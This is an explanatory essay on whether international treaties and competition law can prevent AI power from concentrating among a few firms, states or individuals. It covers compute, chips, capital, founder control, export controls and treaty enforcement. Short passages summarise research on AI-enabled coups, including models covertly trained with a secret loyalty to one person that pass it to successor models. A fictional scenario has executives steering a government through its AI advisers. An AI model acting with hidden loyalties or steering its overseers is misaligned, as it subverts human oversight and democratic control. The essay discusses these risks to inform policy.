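# Whether International Treaties Can Prevent the Centralisation of AI Power

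## What centralisation of AI power means, and what treaties and competition law can do

Centralisation of AI power means that a few companies, states or people gain control over the most capable artificial intelligence and over what it makes possible. A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the leading systems today, and many governments and researchers fear that everyone else will at best be their customers. International treaties are one proposed remedy, since no single government can set rules for developers in several countries. Competition law, called antitrust in the United States, is an older remedy that prohibits cartels, abuse of market dominance and harmful mergers.

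Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A developer trains such a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output is useful. Training takes compute, which means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they perform. Researchers measure that calculation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act places models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a category of "systemic risk". More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute is easier to count and withhold than ideas or data because it is physical and comes from few suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty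 proposals, most of which start from a compute threshold for that reason. Many developers keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the resulting open-weight models.

### Three levels of centralisation

People use the word "centralisation" loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how 272 experts rank AI risks, puts the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of benefits in a single category. The two are worth distinguishing because a country can gain a good deal from AI without controlling any of it. Control can be concentrated at three levels, and in the extreme case described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), "a single country, a single company, or even just one person" holds nearly all global power.

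The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, tracks which language models offer the best performance at each price. Its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, with data up to April 2026, reports that the number of companies with a model in this leading group rose from two to eight in three years, and that a place in the group lasts only a few months. The brief calls the market "oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it, but eight firms that keep overtaking one another are far from a monopoly.

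Centralisation is worse among states. The overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, so competition between their developers does little to reassure governments elsewhere, such as those of Germany or Kenya. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*).

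Power can also gather among a few people inside one company or government. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is a useful example because it had to publish its voting rules before selling shares to the public. According to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders own a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, meant to have five trustees, elects and removes a majority of the board. On paper, about a dozen people have the final say over one of the world's leading AI developers.

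Access to the most advanced AI systems may matter more than votes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system before anyone outside has it, and use it for their own ends. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, gives a reason to take such cases seriously. Large undertakings have always needed many people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak), and somebody had to persuade them that the work was at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce could skip that step. The worry applies equally to governments, where officials might arrange for military AI to be trained to obey a head of state instead of the law.

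### When one level improves and another gets worse

A measure that spreads power at one level can concentrate it at another, as when governments back national champions. Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, plan to merge with the support of both governments, though the deal still awaits final regulatory approval. ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* puts the combined value at around $20 billion. If the deal closes, Germany and Canada will have a stronger developer under their own laws and slightly narrow their gap with the United States, but they will have one developer instead of two. Governments and regulated industries, for which Aleph Alpha had been building specialised models, are probably the customers with the most to lose from that.

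The European Union is moving the same way. In early December 2026 the European Commission was about to adopt new merger guidelines that give officials more room to approve "European champions", according to The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*. In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which supporters had pitched as an answer to a Chinese rival. The old objection to such mergers still applies, since a merger that helps a company compete abroad can leave customers at home with higher prices and fewer choices.

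Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western work towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, into a single project. A merger would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain separate projects. It would also remove rivals with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, weaken the commercial pressure to sell good models widely and cheaply, and tie the project closely to the US government. It is unclear whether a merger would lengthen the American lead over China, since China might merge its own projects in response. Forethought's best guess, held with great uncertainty, is that a single project would do more harm than good because of the power it concentrates.

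Hadshar tells a fictional story that runs through all three levels. A US government afraid of China puts American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives, and the country pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. By 2035, the executives of two companies are steering the council through the AI systems it relies on for advice. The story shows how a policy aimed at a foreign rival could end with a handful of people in charge at home, though it is not evidence that this is likely.

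### Crowding out

The practical fear for outsiders is crowding out, which means losing the ability to build frontier AI, obtain it, or influence it. So far the figures on building and obtaining it look better than that fear suggests. The OECD economists counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the price of using a language model of given quality fell by nearly 80%. Total bills may still rise, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more computation per task. Open-source development has also helped by lowering the cost of entry and giving buyers an alternative to the largest providers.

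However, most of those 47 developers are far from the frontier, where the cost of chips and data centres keeps nearly everyone out. Sellers can also withdraw the cheap access they offer today. The OECD economists warn of "selective access", where a developer keeps its most capable models for itself or for favoured partners, and they expect the risks to competition to grow. A country that buys its AI from abroad can become more productive, but it earns little of the profit from development and is exposed to price rises, interruptions and export controls. Influence is the hardest of the three to measure. A ministry could use excellent, inexpensive foreign AI for years without any say in how the developer trains it or who else can use it.

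### How a treaty works

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Governments negotiate a text, and each state then decides whether to consent to it, often by signing and later ratifying. In many countries, ratification needs a vote in parliament. Article 34 rules out obligations for a state without its consent, so a majority cannot impose a treaty on a state that refuses. States that join must carry out the treaty in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to.

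Companies such as Anthropic cannot join treaties. To bind a company, a government has to turn its treaty promise into domestic law, for instance by requiring a licence for large training runs and enforcing the requirement with inspectors and fines. A treaty on AI therefore constrains developers only where a government is willing and able to enforce it. It does not bind developers in countries that stayed out, and developers in member countries might be tempted to move. Concentration of power inside governments is similarly hard to prevent, because the officials who would have to sign and enforce a rule against it are the same people the rule would restrain.

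The parties to a treaty are responsible for checking compliance, known as verification. The Vienna Convention provides no inspectors, so states that want inspections must provide for them in the particular treaty, as they did for nuclear material under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

States can also leave treaties. Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, a party must give at least twelve months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that this is too long for AI and proposes four months.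 The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the shorter period would let members leave in time if a non-member started building one.

If a state violates a treaty, the main remedy in the Vienna Convention is for the other parties to suspend or end it. In a treaty among many states, they generally need to be unanimous to do so for everyone. This is a strange penalty for breaking a limit on AI training, because it lets the compliant parties drop the limit too. Other options are sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. In the scenario Finke considers, where no party can physically halt another's AI development, the main reason to comply is to avoid damage to one's reputation, which can be a weak incentive. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, 194 parties were due to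 submit emission plans by February 2025, but only 57 had done so by September.

Treaties vary in how much they demand at the outset. States can begin with a framework convention, which sets broad aims and leaves the details to later protocols, as they did on climate change. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, is a framework convention. States can also rely on "soft law" instead of a treaty, meaning codes of conduct, technical standards and voluntary commitments. Soft law is quicker to agree on but isn't legally binding.

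### The three tools of competition law

Competition authorities already have the staff, courts and penalties that a new treaty body would need to acquire. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, lists criminal penalties of up to $100 million for a company and ten years in prison for an individual. Victims can sue for three times their losses.

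Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute of 1890, targets cartels by outlawing agreements in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, but they accept no defence for plain price-fixing or for rivals who divide up a market. Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty of 1957, as amended, also prohibits cartels, including agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement among AI companies to slow down together would seem to fit that description, although Article 101 exempts some agreements that bring progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

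Section 2 of the Sherman Act, on monopolisation, and Article 102 of the EU treaty cover abuse of dominance. Both allow a company to be large but forbid it from using a dominant position to shut out rivals or exploit customers. According to Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026), Gail Slater, former head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division, worries about a dominant cloud provider favouring its own AI products with better prices or priority access to compute.

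Merger control lets governments review acquisitions before they take effect. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must notify the government before large deals. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform through which developers distribute open-source models, for $12.93 billion. Bologa reports that the Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could tie those developers to Nvidia's hardware, and that European regulators have similar questions. The deal falls below the EU's usual threshold for merger approval, which requires at least two of the firms to have more than €250 million each of turnover in the EU. Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year in total. Nvidia has already gone to court over the EU's review of an earlier purchase below the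 threshold, that of the Israeli start-up Run:ai. A ruling is due in December 2026.

All three tools act on companies in markets, and they can keep eight developers from becoming two. But a competition authority cannot require that one of the eight be Brazilian, and the voting rights of Anthropic's founders do not break competition rules. A legislature that wants a single national AI project can also exempt it from competition law.

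### Four positions

People fall into four camps on how to use these instruments. The first holds that no treaty can stop one actor from dominating, because whoever gets far enough ahead in AI will have the means to ignore it. The second wants a treaty that limits every developer at once so that none gets far ahead, for example through a compute cap, which is an agreed limit on the computation used to train any one model. The third wants a treaty to spread ownership of frontier AI, and access to it, across many countries. The fourth thinks existing competition authorities can keep the market open without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

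## How frontier AI development concentrates power

Which camp is right depends partly on why AI power is centralising. Some of the causes are ordinary economics, and competition authorities have dealt with similar problems in other industries for over a century. They can do little about the other causes, which involve company charters, export law and the prospect that rulers and owners will stop needing other people's work.

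### The cost of training

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) splits the cost of a frontier model into three parts. Pre-training, the run that produces a general model, is a large one-off expense. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a use such as answering medical questions, costs much less, and generating each answer costs little by comparison. Because developers spend so much before they can sell anything, the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows.

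Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a training run costs $2 billion. A developer with 100 million users has to recover $20 from each of them, and a developer with 5 million users has to recover $400. If both models stay competitive for five months, that is $4 a month against $80. The smaller company could have equally good researchers and still be unable to match the larger one's prices. (The gap matters less if running costs make up most of the bill, as they may for AI agents.)

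A newcomer cannot easily avoid competing with frontier developers by specialising. One general model can correct prose, plan holidays and find errors in computer code, so a newcomer that serves only law firms still competes with a general model, and customers in other industries pay most of that model's training costs.

Training costs have also grown quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and they report that spending on training compute grew about threefold a year over 15 years. If costs rise faster than the market does, the market can support fewer and fewer developers, and in the extreme case only one. Korinek and Vipra could not tell which would rise faster. So far the market seems to have kept up. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead when they wrote their first draft in September 2023, but 16 developers had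 overtaken the original GPT-4 by November 2024. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The leading group has continued to grow, according to later OECD figures.

This competition may not last. In 2024 the leading developers charged barely enough to cover the cost of generating answers, which left little to pay for training. Search engines and social networks were similar in the early 2000s, when many companies lost money for years before a few survivors took over the market. AI is less prone to concentration than social networks in one respect, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But an AI developer can also use its best model to build the next one (recursive self-improvement), a feedback loop that search engines and social networks lacked.

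Competition law allows a company to win customers because its costs are lower. Authorities can intervene when a struggling developer sells itself to a larger one, but they can't make training cheaper. A treaty with a compute cap could make at least a single training run cheaper over time. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the computation a dollar buys has roughly doubled every two and a half years. At a fixed cap, the $2 billion run would cost about $1 billion two and a half years later. The newcomer's cost per user would fall to $200 and the incumbent's to $10, so the incumbent would keep most of its advantage, but more companies could afford to attempt the run.

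### The chip supply chain

Chip production depends on very few companies, so money alone does not guarantee access to compute. Nvidia, Google and others design AI chips. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's designs provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost every leading AI chip. It needs machines that print extremely fine patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory to feed them data fast enough. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it.

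When supplies run short, the largest buyers are best placed to secure them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the American chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. They also take 80–85% of TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Memory makers have almost nothing left to sell, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, but a start-up with a good chip design can't make a comparable offer. It might outbid a phone maker for the most advanced silicon wafers, since the four designers use only about 11% of them, but it would still need high-bandwidth memory to go with them.

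AI compute is distributed very unevenly between countries. According to figures published on 27 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves around 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

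Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure probably understates the compute Chinese developers can use, because it leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. A separate, very uncertain Epoch AI estimate puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's compute.

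Chips are the easiest part of AI development for a treaty to control, since a few governments have authority over the key chip companies. Several of those governments are middle powers, meaning states with significant economic or technical strength but no leading AI company. The Netherlands and South Korea, for example, have bargaining power over chips that they lack over AI models. Most states do not recognise Taiwan, so it would probably need a special arrangement to take part. The United States and several allies already coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment, but they use them to hold China back rather than to spread compute more widely.

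Competition law is less useful here. ASML does not break the law by being the only company able to build a difficult machine. Authorities can act if a dominant supplier abuses a shortage, for example by sending scarce chips to favoured customers first. Korinek and Vipra mention reports that the US Department of Justice had concerns of this kind about how Nvidia allocates its chips, and about CUDA, the software used to program them. But even a fair allocation would leave most of the chips with the buyers who could pay the most.

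### Capital and the companies behind the labs

Most governments cannot now afford to match the spending of the largest AI companies. The October forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft add up to $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). With a fifth company, the total could reach $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September alone, roughly four times the €43 billion that the EU set aside for its entire Chips Act of 2023. A group of countries that wanted to match just Meta, the smallest spender of the four, would have to spend at least $135 billion in a year.

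OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very fast without owning most of the chips they use. OpenAI rents them mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so both labs depend on a competitor for their most important input.

The cloud companies that supply AI labs with computing often invest in them too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis from a firm with a financial interest in Anthropic, puts Amazon's commitments to the company at up to $33 billion, some of which depends on Anthropic reaching agreed milestones. Chips and computing time account for 54–62% of spending at the leading AI companies that have published a breakdown. Much of what a cloud company invests in a lab may therefore come back as payment for computing. If the lab succeeds, the cloud company profits from both its shares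 and its computing sales.

It is less clear how much control this gives the cloud companies. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this to "strangle" OpenAI in favour of its own models. OpenAI has since found other suppliers, which suggests that a successful lab can bargain its way out of dependence. Cloud companies that invest in labs also have a lot to lose if those labs do badly. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from the rising value of their Anthropic stakes. A small lab with one supplier and no famous product would be in a much weaker position.

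In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that the top labs probably get less than half of the world's AI compute but might take a much larger share within a few years. If they do, universities, start-ups and foreign governments will compete to rent what remains.

Competition authorities can examine investments and exclusive contracts between labs and cloud companies, but they have no grounds to stop Google from spending its own profits on data centres. Governments could use a treaty to pool their money, which is probably the only way most of them could pay for frontier AI. The treaty would have to commit them for several years, since one year's budget would soon be out of date.

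### Data, talent and existing products

Data is the weakest of these advantages. Conversations with users help a developer improve its model, and a better model attracts more users, so a leader could in principle stay ahead forever. But Korinek and Vipra note that user data is not the main source of improvement, and a lagging company can catch up if each extra batch of data improves the model less than the one before.

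Private data matters more. Google can train on YouTube, and Meta on Facebook and Instagram, while companies with such data often block their rivals' web crawlers from collecting it. In a 2024 study that Korinek and Vipra cite, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. New companies therefore have less of the web open to them than OpenAI did when it started. They can train on text generated by other AI models instead, but generating it takes compute, which the largest companies already have.

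Compute also attracts talent. Researchers like to work where they can run large experiments and learn from other good researchers, so a new company usually has to offer higher pay to hire them away. Universities struggle even more to recruit them. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation.

A large company can acquire a rival's staff without buying the rival. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI, a start-up, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups. Competition authorities looked into these deals because they may have much the same effect as takeovers, even though they were not formally takeovers.

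The most durable advantage may be an existing product with hundreds of millions of users. At the end of 2023, Microsoft took 30% of spending on generative AI, although its products ran on OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind, which had its own models, took only 7%. People who already use Microsoft Office or Gmail may never try another company's assistant if those products include a decent one. The OECD economists add that switching gets harder once a company has built AI agents into its computer systems, and that worries about security could push customers to buy AI and security software from the same supplier.

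Competition law is best equipped to address advantages that come from contracts, default settings and the use of data, because authorities can order companies to change these. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest online platforms, already limits their ability to combine data from different services and to favour their own products. Korinek and Vipra suggest applying similar rules to AI developers, and in some cases making companies share data. Forced sharing can conflict with privacy law, though, which tends to help whichever company already has the most data.

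A treaty would add relatively little beyond making it easier for authorities in different countries to work together. Most AI models still offer little support for many languages and perform much worse in them than in English. Competition between American and Chinese companies has not solved this problem, but a treaty might help. Governments could pay for shared data in those languages without waiting for a commercial developer to find them profitable.

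### Voting control

Economies of scale affect how many AI companies survive, and share structures determine how many people control each one. Under the structure described in Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale, a special share gives the founders a narrow majority of general votes but carries no right to profits. The founders also own ordinary shares, which will give each of them 1.6% of the total vote after the sale, according to the Financial Express. Together, the seven founders will therefore own a little over a fifth of the ordinary shares and cast about 61% of the votes.

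As few as four people could control Anthropic, because a majority of its seven founders directs the special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but giving away ordinary shares would not affect the special one, so they could part with most of their wealth in the company and still control it.

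The main check on Anthropic's leaders is the trust that chooses most of the company's board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and must act through the directors it appoints. Business partners have less say, because the separate class of shares intended mainly for them carries no general voting rights. Any power they have over the company more likely comes from contracts.

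Anthropic argues that this arrangement protects its mission from shareholders who want quick profits. The filing warns investors that the company may delay or give up profitable opportunities for the sake of its public-benefit purpose. The argument is reasonable if one trusts the founders, but the same votes would protect them if they became reckless. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose recent share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk alone. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

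No treaty or competition law currently limits founders' control of frontier AI companies. Company law allows it, and investors who object can refuse to buy the shares. A government could make independent oversight a condition of a licence to train frontier models, and a treaty could oblige its members to do so. But since nearly all these companies are in the United States or China, those two governments could each pass such a rule without a treaty, and other countries' signatures would change very little.

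### Governments that decide who may use a model

A government can override all of those votes. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber defence partners. Three days later the company received an order under US export control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access that evening. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

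The government issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify flaws in software. Anthropic thought the order was excessive. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in tests. The company still trained a new filter to block the technique. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff for joint research and a share of its compute for testing.

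American users were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, the more powerful model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government initially allowed over 100 US companies and federal agencies to use it again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

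The interruption lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's older models worked throughout, so the practical harm was probably modest. But it showed that a foreign hospital or ministry could lose a frontier model overnight because of a decision its own government had no part in. Buying from a second American company would offer little protection, since the US government could send that company the same letter.

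The next suspension might also be easier to sustain. The June order hurt Americans because Anthropic had to cut them off too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If companies introduce such checks, a government could exclude foreigners without disrupting its own citizens' access, and would face much less pressure at home to back down.

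Competition law does not help against a government's own security policy. A treaty could, because states can negotiate over export controls. The United States could promise its treaty partners advance notice, a stated reason for any suspension, or continued access to models they already use. The exceptions would be the weak point, because trade treaties usually let a state take measures it considers necessary for its security, and the US government gave national security as its reason in June. American rules on chip exports have also changed repeatedly since October 2022, so other governments would have good reason to doubt a promise that carried no penalty for breaking it.

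### When rulers and owners no longer need people

None of the mechanisms so far removes leaders' need for other people's cooperation, the old limit on power that Hadshar describes. Workers can refuse, resign, strike or leak documents, but these actions would constrain leaders much less if AI systems could replace the workers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could help a person or small group seize a state. A coup normally fails if enough soldiers and officials disobey. Military AI loyal to a head of state would remove that obstacle. Exclusive access to the best systems might also remove it, because a small group could use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone trying to stop it. The paper also warns that someone inside a developer could covertly train a model to serve one person, and that the model could pass this secret loyalty on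 to its successors if it helps to build them.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine describe a slower process that doesn't require anyone to break the law. They compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil depends less on taxes from a productive population, so it has less reason to provide good schools or listen to voters. If AI did most of the work in an economy, governments and companies everywhere could end up in that position, and ordinary people would lose their bargaining power along with their jobs. The comparison also suggests that this outcome is not inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward.

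Both arguments are forecasts. Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, and armies, power stations and chip factories still need many people. But some early evidence suggests that the power to refuse is shifting. Bove reports that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Department of Defense then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A few executives made a choice that would once have fallen partly to the soldiers and analysts asked to do the work. Another company might agree to such uses, and a government with its own models would not need a company's permission.

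Competition law helps with one part of this problem. If several companies sell systems of similar quality, no small group has the best AI to itself. But competing developers offer little protection if they all sell to the same president and their models follow his orders. A treaty to prevent this would have to govern how states use AI on their own citizens, and human rights treaties show how hard such promises are to enforce. Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose are domestic, such as training military AI to refuse illegal orders and letting outside experts inspect models for hidden loyalties. Parliaments could require both without a treaty, and they will find it easier while governments still depend on human soldiers and taxpayers.

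## The case that treaties cannot stop one actor from dominating

Governments could negotiate over several causes of centralisation, including export controls and the supply of chips. Sceptics of AI treaties expect such an agreement to fail, and to fail soonest when one actor is about to pull far ahead, which is when everyone else would need it most.

### Cheating, staying out and catching up

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that governments break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that no agreement on AI safety will ever bind illiberal states. They expect that if the United States limits its own industry, its rivals will use the time to catch up or overtake it.

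A government that expects to need a weapon can sign a treaty banning it and cheat, or refuse to sign. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a huge secret weapons programme, according to *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023). More than 30 states, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines.

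Inspectors would also have a harder job than they had with nuclear weapons, which need rare or bulky components. McBride and Thierer think inspectors would need to see models, data and code that nobody would hand over. They point out that AI companies refused to give even the earliest government safety institutes early access to their models. In 2026, Anthropic did promise the US government earlier access to its future models, but a company will accept its own government as an inspector much more readily than a foreign one.

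In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. Two of the contributors, Vaynman and Volpe, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost identical and run through the whole economy. An inspector thorough enough to catch a violation would therefore also learn the other side's military and industrial secrets.

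Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general but not for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks. Building it would require enormous data centres that satellites could see, and the economy would not yet depend on the result. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or do it with much less compute.

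If every government cheats when it feels threatened, as the sceptics claim, the United States would cheat too, and a treaty would put it at no particular disadvantage. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the United States would still be at a disadvantage, because the rule of law makes American companies more or less obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. This has some merit, because American companies have to worry about courts, journalists and whistleblowers. But the United States can leave a treaty openly, as it did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so it would not have to keep obeying rules that China was breaking. If the asymmetry is as large as the think tank believes, a treaty would not prevent domination and might only change which country dominates.

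### Whether American leadership is desirable

McBride and Thierer also want the United States to stay ahead. They expect American leadership to benefit other countries, and they think it would be dangerous for liberal democracies if China set the terms. This argument for American leadership is separate from their claim that treaties fail. A German minister could agree with everything they say about cheating and conclude that Germany needs its own frontier developer.

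Their worry about rivals catching up depends heavily on this second claim. Someone worried about centralisation should welcome a narrower gap, even though someone who wants the United States to stay in front will not, as long as the rivals end up roughly level with it and don't overtake it. So the objection counts against a treaty to prevent centralisation only if other states would ignore limits that the United States obeyed.

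Both support international dialogue on AI safety, and Thierer thinks that even treaties without penalties can shape norms. But he notes that when over 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a statement on the responsible use of military AI in February 2023, it won this support by avoiding substantial commitments. China later refused to sign a similar document, even though it was not binding.

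### Why the leader has least reason to sign

Some arguments against treaties apply even if everyone is honest. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, says that the United States has "no incentive" to constrain its AI industry through a treaty, because it hosts many of the largest companies and can regulate them at home. China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models and training methods. Many middle powers are anxious about losing access to frontier AI and have become less keen on strict rules.

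The US government can restrain Anthropic without a treaty, but it can't restrain a Chinese developer that way. If it feared Chinese AI enough, it might accept limits on its own companies in return for Chinese restraint. But Chatham House shows that a US government confident of winning the AI race has little to gain from that exchange.

A central argument of *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) is that a state unsure whether it will win a race has reason to want limits, as insurance against losing. That reason fades as the state becomes surer of victory. Leaders also overrate their leads. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that it soon would. Governments would therefore find a treaty easiest to agree on before anyone was far ahead,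 when domination would still seem remote.

Negotiators may have little time to agree on a treaty. The Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for multilateral arms control talks, has produced no major agreement for more than a quarter of a century, and campaigners have sought a treaty against autonomous weapons since 2013 without success. A company's place among the leading language models, by contrast, lasts only a few months. Technical progress also weakens any limits that negotiators agree on. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on image recognition in which better methods halved the computation needed to train a given model every six months. If frontier AI improved at that rate, developers could build the same model with about a thousandth of the computation after five years of talks, and a compute cap chosen at the start would be almost useless by the end. Negotiators could partly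 solve this by letting a technical body lower the cap without a new treaty, but governments would then have to trust that body with a decision that mattered greatly to them.

### Enforcement at home

A government that signs a treaty in good faith still has to make its companies comply, and in China it would also have to make local officials comply. Between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air-quality monitors. The cheating subsided only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. AI companies and data centres now bring provinces growth and prestige, much as factories did, so local officials would have similar reasons to delay an inspection or overlook a large training run. A company could also train several smaller models, each below the treaty's limit, and combine them later.

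Chinese regulators have little independence to resist such pressure, but they can still be effective when the national leadership wants them to be. By most accounts, China regulates its civil nuclear industry well, and international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies there. Local evasion is therefore most serious if Beijing is half-hearted about a treaty. If Beijing had decided to cheat, an independent regulator would not help.

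Western governments would have trouble too, because a democratic government could honestly but wrongly believe that its companies were complying. Chatham House points out that regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to test frontier models themselves, so they depend on what companies tell them or agree to show them. In 2023 the British government promised its new AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which is generous by public standards but less than major AI labs spend in a week.

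### The lack of a precedent

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort ways of governing AI by who enforces the rules and when the rules apply. The enforcers can be professional and industry groups, national governments or international bodies. The rules can apply to a technology's development, its spread to new owners, or its use. This gives nine combinations, from researchers' norms about what to publish to an international inspectorate. For military AI, they think only four arrangements might work.

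| Arrangement | How it works | Who has frontier AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | A club of leading states keeps the technology, agrees on norms for using it and compensates the others | A few states | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Verifiable limits | All states, including the leaders, limit development and let others check | Several states at a similar level | No clear one among major powers |
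| International monopoly | One international body controls the most advanced systems | A shared institution | A failed American plan of 1946 for atomic energy |
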